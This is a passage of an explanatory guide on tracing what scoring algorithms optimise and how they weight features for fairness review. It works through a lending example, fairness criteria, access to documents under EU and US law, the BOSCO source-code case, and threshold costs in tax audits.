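# Tracing What an Algorithm Optimises and How Its Features Are Weighted, for Fairness Review

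## Objectives, feature weights and fairness criteria

A scoring system is a rule that turns recorded facts about a person into a number. Banks, employers and public agencies use such numbers to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a place on a course. How the system treats people depends mainly on its objective function, the quantity its builders set it to maximise or minimise, and its feature weights, the numbers by which it multiplies each input. In a fairness review, an auditor checks whether the decisions affect groups such as women or an ethnic minority unequally, and whether that conflicts with a standard set by the institution or the law. Tracing is the part of the review in which the auditor recovers the objective and the weights and works out who gains and loses from them.

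Much of the present concern behind such reviews took shape in American employment law. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, published in the *California Law Review* in 2016, Barocas and Selbst (2014) argued that a model built from past records can repeat old prejudice without anybody intending it. They also noted that US law lets an employer defend a practice that falls harder on a protected group (a "disparate impact") if the practice predicts performance at work. Since employers mine data to find such predictors, a model could survive a legal challenge even where its correlations come from past exclusion. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, joint evidence to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, Barocas and Selbst (2015) argued that the problem starts as early as the first step of a project, when an employer who wants "good" staff has to choose a measurable definition of good.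 The possible definitions differ in how hard they fall on protected groups.

### A lending model with three features

An invented lender shows how the parts fit together. Its records state, for every past borrower, whether that person repaid in full within two years: 1 for yes, 0 for no. This recorded outcome is the target, or label. The lender also picks three features: monthly income in thousands of pounds, the number of payments missed in the past two years, and years at the current address. Its formula is

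score = 0.50 + (0.10 × income) − (0.15 × missed payments) + (0.02 × years at address)

The lender reads the score as an estimated chance of repayment and approves anyone at 0.75 or above, which makes 0.75 the threshold. An applicant who earns £3,000 a month, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for six years scores 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.77 and gets the loan. Someone identical who moved house a year ago scores 0.67 and does not. Under these weights five years of staying put count for as much as an extra £1,000 a month, though nobody at the lender need ever have chosen that rate of exchange. (A plain sum like this can stray above 1 or below 0, so many real systems add up their weights on another scale, the log-odds.)

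Training sets the weights. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the "screener", the formula that scores each applicant, from the "trainer", the procedure that produces the formula from past cases. The trainer starts with initial weights, scores every past borrower, and compares each score with what the borrower did. A loss function determines how heavily each error counts. A common choice is to square the error, so a score of 0.7 adds 0.09 to the total for a borrower who repaid and 0.49 for one who did not. The objective function here is the sum of these losses over all past borrowers, and the trainer adjusts the weights until no further change reduces it.

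A simple example shows how minimising squared error produces a specific weight. Suppose the only feature is whether someone has missed a payment. Of 100 past borrowers with a clean record, 90 repaid, and of 100 with a missed payment, 60 repaid. If everyone with a clean record gets the score *s*, their squared errors add up to 90(1 − *s*)² + 10*s*². This total is 10 when *s* is 0.8, 9 when it is 0.9 and 10 when it is 1. The score that minimises it is 0.9, the share who repaid. By the same reasoning, borrowers with a missed payment get 0.6. The weight on a missed payment is the difference, −0.30.

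Suppose the lender now changes only the target, training the model to predict whether a loan earned more than £200, including late fees. If 70 of the punctual borrowers and 75 of the late ones passed that mark, the weight on a missed payment becomes +0.05. A missed payment, which used to reduce an applicant's chance of getting a loan, now increases it.

The threshold also depends on which losses the lender counts. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) shows that if a wrong approval and a wrong refusal cost the same, the best rule approves anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds one half. If wrong approvals cost more than wrong refusals, the threshold rises. If the invented lender earns £100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £300 on one that goes bad, it breaks even at a chance of 0.75. This calculation leaves out the harm to an applicant who is wrongly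 refused. A lender that counted that harm would set a lower threshold.

### From a business goal to a target

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that in machine learning the past data, rather than the programmer, mostly determine how much each feature matters. If left-handed police officers have performed no differently from right-handed ones, training will give handedness no weight. People have more influence when they choose the past cases, the candidate features and, above all, the outcome to predict. A police force that trains its hiring model on arrests will rank highly the applicants likely to make arrests, and will pass over some who would have got on well with the neighbourhood.

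Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how one company chose what its models would predict. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at the company, a large American e-commerce firm. A subsidiary collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. The project manager wanted better leads, and his colleagues agreed that a good lead was one that a dealer could finance. They planned to predict which dealer would finance which person, but few dealers shared their approval decisions. The team turned instead to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of the leads. It then defined a good lead as one with a score above 500, because it had gathered from market analysis and word of mouth that such a score greatly improved a person's chances of getting financed. The models did little better than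 a coin flip for scores near 500, and the company halted the project.

The dealer-matching target would have sent most people to some dealer, whereas the credit-score target would have sent a person with a score of 480 to none, even if dealers had financed such people before. Matching was not necessarily fairer, since it would have reproduced any prejudices in the dealers' earlier decisions. Passi and Barocas found that the staff never explicitly debated any of this. The cost and availability of data had far more influence on the choice of target.

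They add that a choice of target can produce unfairness in several ways. The outcome may be unevenly spread across groups, or harder to predict for some groups from the available features. The records may also be less accurate for some groups, as when arrests are used as a proxy for crime. This is one source of what later sections call label choice bias. Ordinary accuracy checks miss these errors because the test data contain the same faulty labels as the training data.

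### Three fairness criteria

Whether a target or a weight conflicts with fairness depends on which measure of fairness the institution has in mind. Researchers have proposed dozens, which Barocas and colleagues reduce to essentially three. The table illustrates these with ten loan applicants, five in group A and five in group B. The score takes only two values, and the lender approves the high scorers. The example assumes it is known whether each applicant would repay.

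| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, would repay | 3 | 1 |
| High score, would default | 0 | 0 |
| Low score, would repay | 1 | 2 |
| Low score, would default | 1 | 2 |

Statistical parity means equal rates of a given decision across groups. The lender fails this test because it approves 60% of group A and 20% of group B. A looser version requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher, a figure that some writers connect with American disparate-impact law. The lender fails this too, since its lower rate is a third of the higher. But equal approval rates alone would not prove much. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The people chosen carelessly then perform worse, which gives their whole group a bad record.

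Error-rate parity compares error rates between groups among people who would behave alike. The lender refuses one of the four members of group A who would repay (25%) and two of the three in group B (67%). It approves nobody who would default in either group. The criterion therefore holds for wrong approvals but fails for wrong refusals. Reviewers need to be careful with the terms "false positive" and "false negative", because their meanings swap if the model predicts default instead of repayment.

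Calibration means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. It holds here because, in both groups, every high scorer repays and half of the low scorers do. The lender could truthfully advertise its score as calibrated while turning away creditworthy members of group B more than twice as often as those of group A.

Suppose the lender closes the approval gap by accepting two of group B's four low scorers, and only one of these two repays. Both groups now have an approval rate of 60%. But the lender approves one of the two defaulters in group B while still refusing the only defaulter in group A, and all approved applicants in group A repay, compared with two-thirds in group B.

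Calibration and statistical parity cannot both hold when two groups repay at different overall rates. If each score went with the same repayment rate in both groups, and both had the same spread of scores, their overall repayment rates would have to be equal. When repayment rates differ, equalising error rates would also make the same decision right more often in one group than in the other, unless the predictions were perfect.

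Critics of error-rate parity point out that when outcome rates differ between groups, even the best possible predictor will generally make mistakes at different rates in each group, and a lender that forces the error rates to match makes its predictions worse for somebody. Barocas and colleagues reply that unequal error rates still show who is harmed by the mistakes, and that reporting them gives the lender a reason to collect better data. They do not think meeting any one criterion establishes fairness. A reviewer has no definite claim to test if an institution promises "fair" lending without naming a criterion.

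### Protected attributes and proxy features

The three-feature formula does not include sex or ethnicity. A lender uses a protected attribute directly when the attribute is itself a feature in the model, and uses a proxy when another feature carries information about the attribute. Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, describe the two relevant legal doctrines in American credit pricing: disparate treatment, where a lender considers a forbidden characteristic directly, and disparate impact, where neutral-looking conduct has a discriminatory effect.

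Years at the current address could well be a proxy for age or immigration status, even if the lender didn't intend it, because young people and recent immigrants tend to have moved recently. In one documented case, Evolv, a firm that estimated staff turnover for employers, found that the distance between home and work was among the best predictors. Evolv knew that racial segregation in housing tied distance to race, and it dropped the feature. Barocas and Selbst told the Commission that other companies went on using it. They conceded that there is no obvious way to say how strong such a correlation must be before it becomes a concern.

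Deleting the protected attribute from the data often changes a model's decisions very little, because the model can reconstruct the attribute from the remaining features. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to Pinterest, which had only a faint statistical link with being female. A full browsing history contains many clues of that strength, and together they identify gender with high accuracy.

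Using race directly as a feature can also help a disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and colleagues describe teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. If those students then do better at university than their letters suggested, only a model that includes race as a feature can detect the pattern and correct for it. Yet much of discrimination law aims to stop decision-makers from considering race at all.

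### Inspecting the design or testing the outcomes

Scholars disagree about how much tracing can accomplish. Kleinberg and colleagues first point out that it is hard to prove a person discriminated. A manager may lie about why she rejected an applicant, or may not know. When experimenters sent employers identical CVs under different names, the white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, but that statistic does not establish why one manager rejected one applicant. With an algorithm, an investigator can find out which outcome the builders chose, which features they supplied and which past cases they used, and can change one fact about an applicant to see whether the score changes. Kleinberg and colleagues hold that this makes it possible to attribute a gap between groups to particular design choices or to disadvantages that arose before the decision. An outsider with the data could even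 repeat the training. If the resulting formula predicts the chosen outcome much better than the firm's own, something other than prediction may have shaped the firm's formula.

Tracing what an algorithm optimises and how it weights its features depends on firms keeping their training data and records, which they may not do unless the law requires it. Systems that retrain constantly, such as search engines and online advertising, may leave no stored version to examine. Investigators also have to run the model, because reading the code will not reveal what it does.

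Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, argues that machine learning has made the scrutiny of inputs obsolete in consumer credit. On this view, excluding protected characteristics is futile because the other inputs reveal them, and exclusion can even widen the gap between groups. Restricting lenders to a short list of approved features reduces accuracy and may shut out people whom richer data would show to be creditworthy. Gillis would instead have regulators focus on testing how a lender's model affects different groups. Oxford Law Blogs' *Discriminating Credit Algorithms* (2020), a summary of the argument, adds that it may be impossible to identify which inputs produce a given gap, and acknowledges that judging a policy by its effects alone has always met resistance in discrimination law. Gillis's evidence comes from a simulated lender that combines real mortgage applications from Boston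 with invented default rates, adjusted to published statistics. The simulation is good evidence that excluding inputs can fail, but much weaker evidence of how often it fails at actual lenders.

Views differ within each camp. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, proposes a statistical test of inputs, meant to stop a model from penalising members of protected groups who do have the quality the decision-maker is looking for. Regulators who test outcomes still have to decide which ones to test. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2026) criticises enforcement for paying too little attention to gaps in validity, meaning differences in how well a score predicts for different groups.

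The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different things. Gillis's objections concern features, whereas much of what Kleinberg and colleagues want to inspect is the outcome the builders chose as the target. In the invented lending model, switching the target from repayment to profit reverses the weight on missed payments, and a reviewer could find that switch in the project's records however many features the model had. But a lender with a sensible target and unobjectionable features might still approve 60% of one group and 20% of another, which nobody would know without counting approvals by group. The harder disagreement, which remains open, is whether an investigator who has measured such a gap in a working system can trace it to one design choice.

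A reviewer first obtains the documents, code and data, then lists everything the system optimises and tests whether the target matches the institution's goal. The reviewer then examines how each weight was set and how it affects different people. When a model is too complex to understand directly, or access to it is too limited, the reviewer measures the influence of its features or infers the objective from its outputs. Finally, the reviewer tries other objectives and weights to see whether the gap between groups could have been smaller.

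## Obtaining the documents, code and data

A reviewer who asks a firm for "the algorithm" may get a slide presentation and nothing more. It is better to name each item, because different people usually settle the objective and the weights at different times and record them in different places. For a model trained on past cases, such as the invented lender's, the request should cover:

- The definition of the target, with the code that computes it from the raw records. A memo might define the target as "repaid", while the code counts only loans repaid within two years.
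- The training code and its configuration, which show the loss function and any limits on the weights, such as a rule that a weight may not fall below zero.
- The sample weights, which are multipliers that make some past cases count for more than others during training.
- The model-selection metric. Teams often train several candidate models and keep one. If they keep the most profitable, profit is part of the objective even though the loss function never mentions it.
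- The list of features with their encodings, the rules that turn a raw entry into a number.
- The weight history: every dated version of the weights, with a note of who changed them and why. Changes that somebody made by hand after training show up here.
- Memos about the threshold, which show whose losses the firm counted when it chose the cut-off.
- Scored records of past applicants, giving each person's inputs, score, decision, later outcome if known, and group membership. Without these nobody can count approvals or errors by group.

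Sample weights are easy to overlook. In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 late borrowers and 90 of 100 punctual ones repaid, the weight on a missed payment was −0.30. Suppose the lender now counts every default twice because defaults are expensive. The best score for borrowers with a missed payment falls to 60/(60 + 80) = 0.43, and the best score for the others falls to 90/(90 + 20) = 0.82, so the weight becomes −0.39. The target, the features and the past cases have not changed, so a reviewer without the sample weights could not explain why a missed payment now lowers the score more.

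Encodings matter most where information is missing. If the lender's software enters a 0 when it finds no address history, a recent immigrant who has spent six years in the same flat loses 0.12. This lowers their score from 0.77 to 0.65, which changes the decision from approval to refusal.

Some of these items may not exist. A reviewer at the company Passi and Barocas studied would have found no memo on the fairness of the target. The reviewer would have learned more from the target definitions the team abandoned and why it abandoned them.

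### Four levels of access

Few reviewers get everything on the list. Their access falls roughly into four levels: past outputs only, the right to submit queries, documentation, and the full model with its data.

| Question | Outputs only | Queries | Documentation | Full model and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do approval rates differ between groups? | Yes, if the records include group membership | No | Only as the firm reports them | Yes, with group membership |
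| Would changing one fact about an applicant change the result? | Sometimes, by comparing similar cases | Yes | In general terms | Yes |
| What was the model trained to predict? | Only by inference | Only by inference | Yes, as the firm states it | Yes |
| Would another target or set of weights narrow the gap? | No | No | Only if the firm tested it | Yes, by retraining |

A reviewer who has only the outputs could find the gap in the invented lender's approval rates but would miss most wrong refusals, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

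Queries reveal more about the weights. If the lender returns a score, four queries recover its entire formula: one for a baseline applicant and one for each of the three features, with only that feature changed. If it returns only a yes or a no, the reviewer has to search for the point at which the answer flips. For someone with one missed payment and six years at the same address, approval starts at an income of £2,800 a month. For the same person with a clean record, it starts at £1,300. A missed payment therefore has the same effect as a £1,500 drop in monthly income. Yes-or-no answers reveal the relative sizes of the weights but not the weights themselves, because doubling every number in the formula, along with the threshold, would not change any decision. Queries alone also cannot measure the gap between groups, because invented applicants don't show who actually applies.

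The levels of access do not form a strict ranking. Documentation can establish what the firm meant to predict, which no number of queries can, but a reviewer who has only documents cannot tell whether they are true. Documents and scored records together are much more useful than either alone, because the reviewer can check one against the other.

### The technical file under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a "high-risk" system to write a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. Under point 2(b), the provider must state "what the system is designed to optimise for", how relevant its different parameters are, and the reasoning behind the main design choices. Other points cover labelling procedures, dated and signed test reports, accuracy for specific groups of people, and changes to the system over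 its life.

The annex covers much of the request list, but it does not mention source code, sample weights, thresholds or individual scored records. The word "parameters" is also ambiguous. Engineers use it for the numbers set during training, but in ordinary usage it can mean the inputs. A provider could probably satisfy point 2(b) with a paragraph saying that income matters more than address history, so a reviewer who wants the numbers should ask for them separately.

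Annex XI has a nearly identical line for general-purpose models, such as large language models (*Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya). It is less useful for a fairness review, because if a lender builds a credit tool on someone else's language model, the model developer's file will describe how the developer trained the model but not the lender's own target or threshold.

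*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which the National Law Review says include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A bank could therefore keep using a credit model from 2026 for years without anyone having to write the file.

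Even when the file exists, few people will be entitled to read it. It is intended for the national authorities and the "notified bodies" that certify some high-risk systems. An equality body, or another public body that enforces non-discrimination law, can request documents from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The regulator must obtain them from the firm where necessary. The AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the European Commission, directly supervises some systems, including those built into very large online platforms. It can order a firm to give access to a system and explain it, and can appoint outside experts and auditors to help. Journalists, academics and refused applicants have no right of access under these provisions.

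EU law treats some data on group membership, such as ethnicity and health, as special categories of personal data. The Omnibus lets firms process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if no other party can access them, and the firm must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. An outside reviewer who wants approval rates by ethnicity may therefore have to write the analysis code, let the firm run it, and receive only the totals. The reviewer should also ask early, before the firm deletes the data.

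### Explanations for individuals and platform users

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has serious effects on them. The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it reported to her suggested very good credit. An Austrian court asked an expert what the woman would need to check this. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different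 entries earned the same value (the encodings in the request list above). The expert also wanted scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. The Court said a complex formula would not be enough, because it would not be a concise and intelligible explanation, but the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far the result would have changed with different personal data. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score Dun & Bradstreet had reported, the company also had to explain how it reached that assessment.

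Statements of this kind can reveal weights. Suppose the invented lender refuses the applicant who scored 0.67 and tells her that without the missed payment she would have scored 0.82. The difference, 0.15, is the weight on a missed payment. If the lender says only that she would have got the loan, she can work out that the weight is at least 0.08, provided she knows her score and the threshold of 0.75.

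The right belongs to the person concerned and covers the decision about that person, so a reviewer comparing groups would have to recruit many volunteers and pool their answers. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that governments were still negotiating amendments to the GDPR in April 2026, so the law may also change.

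Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires online platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see. Platforms must identify the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. Anyone can read these descriptions, but they do not have to include numerical weights.

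The United States has no federal equivalent of Annex IV, and state rules differ. Employment regulations from California's Civil Rights Council, in effect since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. This keeps the data available for an investigation or lawsuit but does not give outsiders access to it. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 requires employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. Reviewers can learn from these notices which employers use AI in these decisions, but not how the systems work.

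### Source code from a public body: the BOSCO case

Freedom-of-information law can provide more access when the system belongs to the state. BOSCO is a Spanish government program that electricity companies use to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount on their bills. In 2018, Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public authorities, asked for the program's source code and documentation. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Spain's transparency council gave Civio the right to the technical specification, the test results and other documents explaining how the program worked, but not the code. Two lower courts upheld the refusal.

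Spain's Supreme Court reversed those decisions on 11 September 2025 and held that the government should release the code. Civio (2025) reports that the court rejected the claim that intellectual property or national security can be an absolute limit on access to public information. Civio was still waiting for the code at the end of the year, seven years after its first request, according to its *Management Report 2025*.

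As a fallback, Civio asked for only the part of the code that makes the decision, so that it could check whether the program applied the criteria set by law. A reviewer can make the same request, since that part and the encodings would be enough to answer most of a fairness review's questions about the rule. An authority also has less reason to withhold the decision code than the code that handles passwords and databases.

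### The case for secrecy

Firms and public bodies defend secrecy on three main grounds, and the most common is commercial. A lender that has spent years improving its model does not want competitors to copy the weights, and EU law protects information that has commercial value because it is secret. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice accepted this interest but did not treat it as decisive. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the individual may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

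Applicants might also game a formula they could read. If the invented lender published its weights, someone could give their parents' address, claim twenty years there, and gain points without becoming any more likely to repay. As more people did so, the feature would stop predicting repayment, and honest applicants who had moved recently would lose out. The seriousness of this problem depends on the feature. An applicant who starts paying bills on time to improve her score has done what the lender wanted, and she cannot fake this if the lender checks credit records she cannot alter. The objection is also weaker where the rule is already public, as with BOSCO, whose eligibility criteria the Spanish government had set out in a decree.

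The third ground is security. In the BOSCO litigation, a government technology official argued that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach connected databases, which held tax records and information about disability and gender-based violence. The lower courts found this convincing, and the risk is real for a badly secured program. But disclosing some parts of the code is far riskier than disclosing others, and a reviewer can run a copy of the scoring rule on a computer that isn't connected to those databases.

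All three objections are stronger against publication than against confidential review. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can inspect a lender's weights without revealing them to competitors, applicants or attackers. But outsiders then have to trust the auditor, which is harder to accept when the state is deciding who receives a benefit. The Spanish law article *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) argues that algorithms used by public authorities should meet the same transparency standards as regulations, because both determine decisions in advance. For a private lender, confidential access seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the auditor may publish the gaps it finds between groups.

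### Checking that the documents describe the deployed system

This material is of little use if it describes a different system from the one making the decisions. Firms update weights and forget to update the documents. Some published formulas were only approximations, as with the Austrian job-seeker model discussed later. Similarly, readers of X's releases of its feed-ranking code can't be sure what is actually running.

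The most direct check is to re-score real cases. The reviewer, rather than the firm, draws a random sample from the log of past decisions and obtains each applicant's inputs as they were when the decision was made, since a later correction to someone's income would create a false mismatch. The reviewer then applies the documented encodings, weights and threshold to each case and compares the results with the logged scores and decisions. A fixed formula should reproduce every score, except for rounding differences.

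The pattern of mismatches often points to their cause. Suppose the log shows a score of 0.71 and a refusal for the applicant with six years at the same address, but the documented formula gives 0.77. If applicants with one year at their address score 0.01 less than documented, and those with ten years score 0.10 less, the deployed weight on address must be 0.01 per year instead of 0.02. Mismatches that begin on a particular date suggest an unrecorded update. If the scores match but the decisions differ, staff may be overriding the model, or the firm may be using a threshold other than the documented one.

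If 300 randomly drawn cases all match, that is fairly good evidence that the overall mismatch rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of finding no mismatches would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evidence is much weaker for a small group. If group B makes up 5% of applicants, the sample will contain about 15 of its members, and all 15 could plausibly match even if the documents were wrong for one member in six. The reviewer should therefore sample each group separately and add cases close to the threshold, where a small error changes the decision.

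The firm also controls the log, so the reviewer should compare some entries with what applicants were told. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Austrian court saw clear signs that the reported score contradicted the real assessment. It could see them only because the applicant knew that a phone company had refused her.

An outsider can run a rougher version of the test without access to the system if the rule is public. Civio built a web calculator from the eligibility criteria for the electricity discount, and thousands of people used it. Valdivia (2022), writing from Civio's side of the case, reports that some users said the government had refused them aid although the calculator suggested they were eligible. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* dates the foundation's disclosure of significant errors in BOSCO to 2019, six years before Civio won the right to the code. These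 complaints identified particular refusals that somebody could check against the law, but they cannot show how common the errors were, because the people who wrote in were not a random sample and some may have entered their details wrongly.

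## Writing down everything the system optimises

Once the reviewer has documents that match the deployed system, the next step is to write down its objective. The loss function alone is rarely enough, because an institution makes up to nine choices that push a system towards some results and away from others: the stated purpose, the target, the loss function, the sample weights, any penalty on large weights (regularisation), any constraints, the metric for picking the final model, the threshold or capacity limit, and the business measure that decides whether a new version goes live.

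The stated purpose never enters a calculation, but the reviewer needs it to assess everything else. For example, a lender that promises "responsible lending" could train its model on either repayment or profit. The reviewer needs separate tests to determine whether a target is a good proxy for the purpose.

### The training formula

Training combines the target, loss function, sample weights, penalty and constraints:

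minimise over *w*: Σᵢ sᵢ × L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; *w*)) + λ × R(*w*)

subject to Cₖ(*w*) ≤ bₖ for every constraint *k*

- *i* numbers the past cases, and Σᵢ means adding up over all of them.
- xᵢ stands for the features of case *i*, and yᵢ for its recorded target.
- *w* is the full set of weights, and f(xᵢ; *w*) is the score they give to case *i*.
- L is the loss function.
- sᵢ is the sample weight of case *i*.
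- R(*w*) is a penalty that grows with the weights, often the sum of their squares, and λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts.
- Cₖ(*w*) is any quantity the builders want to limit, such as the difference in approval rates between two groups, and bₖ is the highest value they allow.

The invented lender's original objective is the simplest case. It uses squared error as the loss, gives every sample a weight of 1, sets λ to 0 and has no constraints.

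Changing only the loss function can remove a feature from the model. In the earlier example, squared error gave a missed payment a weight of −0.30. If the lender minimises absolute error instead, the total error for the 100 late borrowers, 60 of whom repaid, is 60(1 − *s*) + 40*s*, where *s* is their score. This total is lowest when *s* is 1. The best score for punctual borrowers is also 1, so the weight on a missed payment is zero.

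Sample weights can express a preference, as when the lender counted defaults twice. They can also correct an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to under-represented people. The reviewer should record which purpose the builders intended.

A penalty shrinks weights towards zero, which makes a model less sensitive to flukes in the data. If the lender adds 25 times the square of the missed-payment weight to its squared errors, the best weight moves from −0.30 to −0.20. The penalty shrinks a weight more when few people have the feature. If the records contain ten late borrowers, six of whom repaid, the same penalty leaves a weight of −0.08, and late borrowers score 0.80 instead of 0.60. This helps late borrowers, but the penalty also shrinks weights that count in a small group's favour, such as the weight on a good credit record from abroad. People with such a record then lose points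 that their repayment history would justify.

A constraint overrides the data. Under the profit target the weight on a missed payment was +0.05. If the lender's compliance team forbids any positive weight on that feature, training sets it to zero and gives everyone the same score, 0.725. (Builders can also constrain the gap between groups directly, a remedy discussed later.)

### Picking one model from several

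The team sets λ outside training. It normally tries several values, or several kinds of model, tests each on records it held back, and keeps the one that does best on some metric. That metric can favour different people from those the loss function favours.

Suppose the lender tests two models on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 700 repaid. Model A would have approved 540 of those who repaid and 60 of those who defaulted. Model B would have approved 470 who repaid and 30 who defaulted. Model A is right about 78% of the borrowers and model B about 74%, so a team that selects on accuracy keeps A. But if the lender earns £100 on each good loan and loses £300 on each bad one, A would have made £36,000 and B £38,000. A team that selects on profit therefore keeps B, which would have refused 70 more of the borrowers who repaid.

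### The costs implied by a threshold

The lender derived its threshold from its costs, and a reviewer can often infer the costs from the threshold. Suppose a benefits office investigates a claim when its score *p* exceeds a threshold *t*. Assume that *p* is a calibrated probability of fraud and that correct decisions cost nothing. Investigating an honest claimant is a false positive, with cost c_FP, and not investigating a fraudulent claim is a false negative, with cost c_FN.

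If the office investigates, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × c_FP, since it has made a mistake only if the claim is honest. If it does nothing, its expected cost is *p* × c_FN. Investigating is the cheaper option when

(1 − *p*) × c_FP < *p* × c_FN, which rearranges to *p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The office therefore minimises its expected cost by setting *t* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN). Rearranged, the formula gives the cost ratio c_FP / c_FN = *t* / (1 − *t*). A threshold of 0.66 implies a ratio of 0.66/0.34, so the office is acting as if a false positive were about 1.9 times as costly as a false negative. A threshold of 0.20 implies a ratio of 0.25, which would be hard to reconcile with a promise to protect honest claimants from needless investigation.

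The inference assumes that the scores are calibrated. If only 40% of claims that score 0.66 are fraudulent, the implied ratio is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.7. If 66% of the claims with that score are fraudulent in group A but only 50% in group B, the ratio is 1.9 for A and 1 for B, and the office investigates members of group B on weaker evidence.

Sample weights can also distort calibration. When the lender counted each default twice in training, late borrowers scored 0.43 although 60% of them repaid. With these weights, the threshold score of 0.75 corresponds to a true repayment chance of about 0.86, which implies a cost ratio of 6 to 1. The ratio should be only 3 to 1, based on the lender's own figures. The lender has counted the cost of default twice, once in training and again in the threshold, and a reviewer who looked at either choice alone would miss this.

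The formula is also misleading when how serious a mistake is varies a lot from case to case, or when staff have a third option, such as asking for more documents. An office that copied its threshold from another agency may never have considered how serious different mistakes are. In that case, the ratio describes how the office behaves but isn't evidence of what anyone intended.

Often a capacity limit sets the threshold. If the office has staff for 500 investigations, it investigates the 500 claims with the highest scores, and the lowest of those scores is the threshold. The threshold rises when investigators leave, even though nobody has changed their mind about the harm of a wrongful investigation. The reviewer should then record the limit and who set it, and leave the cost ratio blank.

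### Release decisions

The last choice is whether to release a new version. Suppose the invented lender trains on repayment but releases a version only if a three-month trial raises total income, including late fees. A version that steered struggling borrowers away from loans they would repay late might reduce fee income and be rejected. After several rounds, the released versions would favour people who pay late but eventually repay, even though no training run included fees. The reviewer should ask for the trial results of rejected versions, because the reason for a rejection is direct evidence of the measure used to decide releases.

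TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) gives a public example. TIGTA is the inspector general that oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. To evaluate a new model for selecting audits, the IRS considers the dollars assessed, the revenue protected and the share of audits that change nothing. It also planned to estimate the racial make-up of the people it audited, but it had set no goal for reducing racial differences and had not defined what result would count as failing on fairness.

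### Two taxpayers and four rankings

Tax audits show how much these choices matter, because the agency can examine only a small share of returns and has to rank them. One taxpayer might have a 90% chance of owing an extra $1,000, while another has a 20% chance of owing an extra $20,000.

Audits also differ in cost. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that auditing a return that claims the EITC costs about $370 on average if the return has substantial business income and $23 if it does not. Suppose the second taxpayer has a business and the first does not.

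| Quantity the agency ranks by | First taxpayer | Second taxpayer | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of owing anything extra | 90% | 20% | First |
| Expected money recovered | $900 | $4,000 | Second |
| Expected money minus audit cost | $877 | $3,630 | Second |
| Expected money per dollar of audit cost | $39 | $11 | First |

A classifier, which is a model trained on a yes-or-no target, predicts the top row. The next row needs regression, here a model trained to predict an amount. The loss function also affects how a regression model ranks the taxpayers. Minimising squared error leads the model towards the average, which is $4,000 for the second taxpayer. Minimising absolute error leads it towards the median, which is $1,000 for the first taxpayer and zero for the second, so the order flips again.

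An agency could defend any of the four rankings. Auditing the first taxpayer carries a 10% risk of bothering someone who owes nothing, compared with 80% for the second. If staff can handle only a fixed number of audits, expected money minus cost is the sensible measure for raising revenue. If the budget is fixed instead, return per dollar makes more sense, since $370 pays for 16 audits like the first.

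### Tax audits by income

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, tested these choices on about 71,900 real tax returns from 2010 to 2014, which the IRS had picked at random and checked almost line by line. Random selection matters because ordinary audits reveal the true tax only of people the IRS already suspected. The researchers trained their models on three-quarters of the returns and tested them on the rest.

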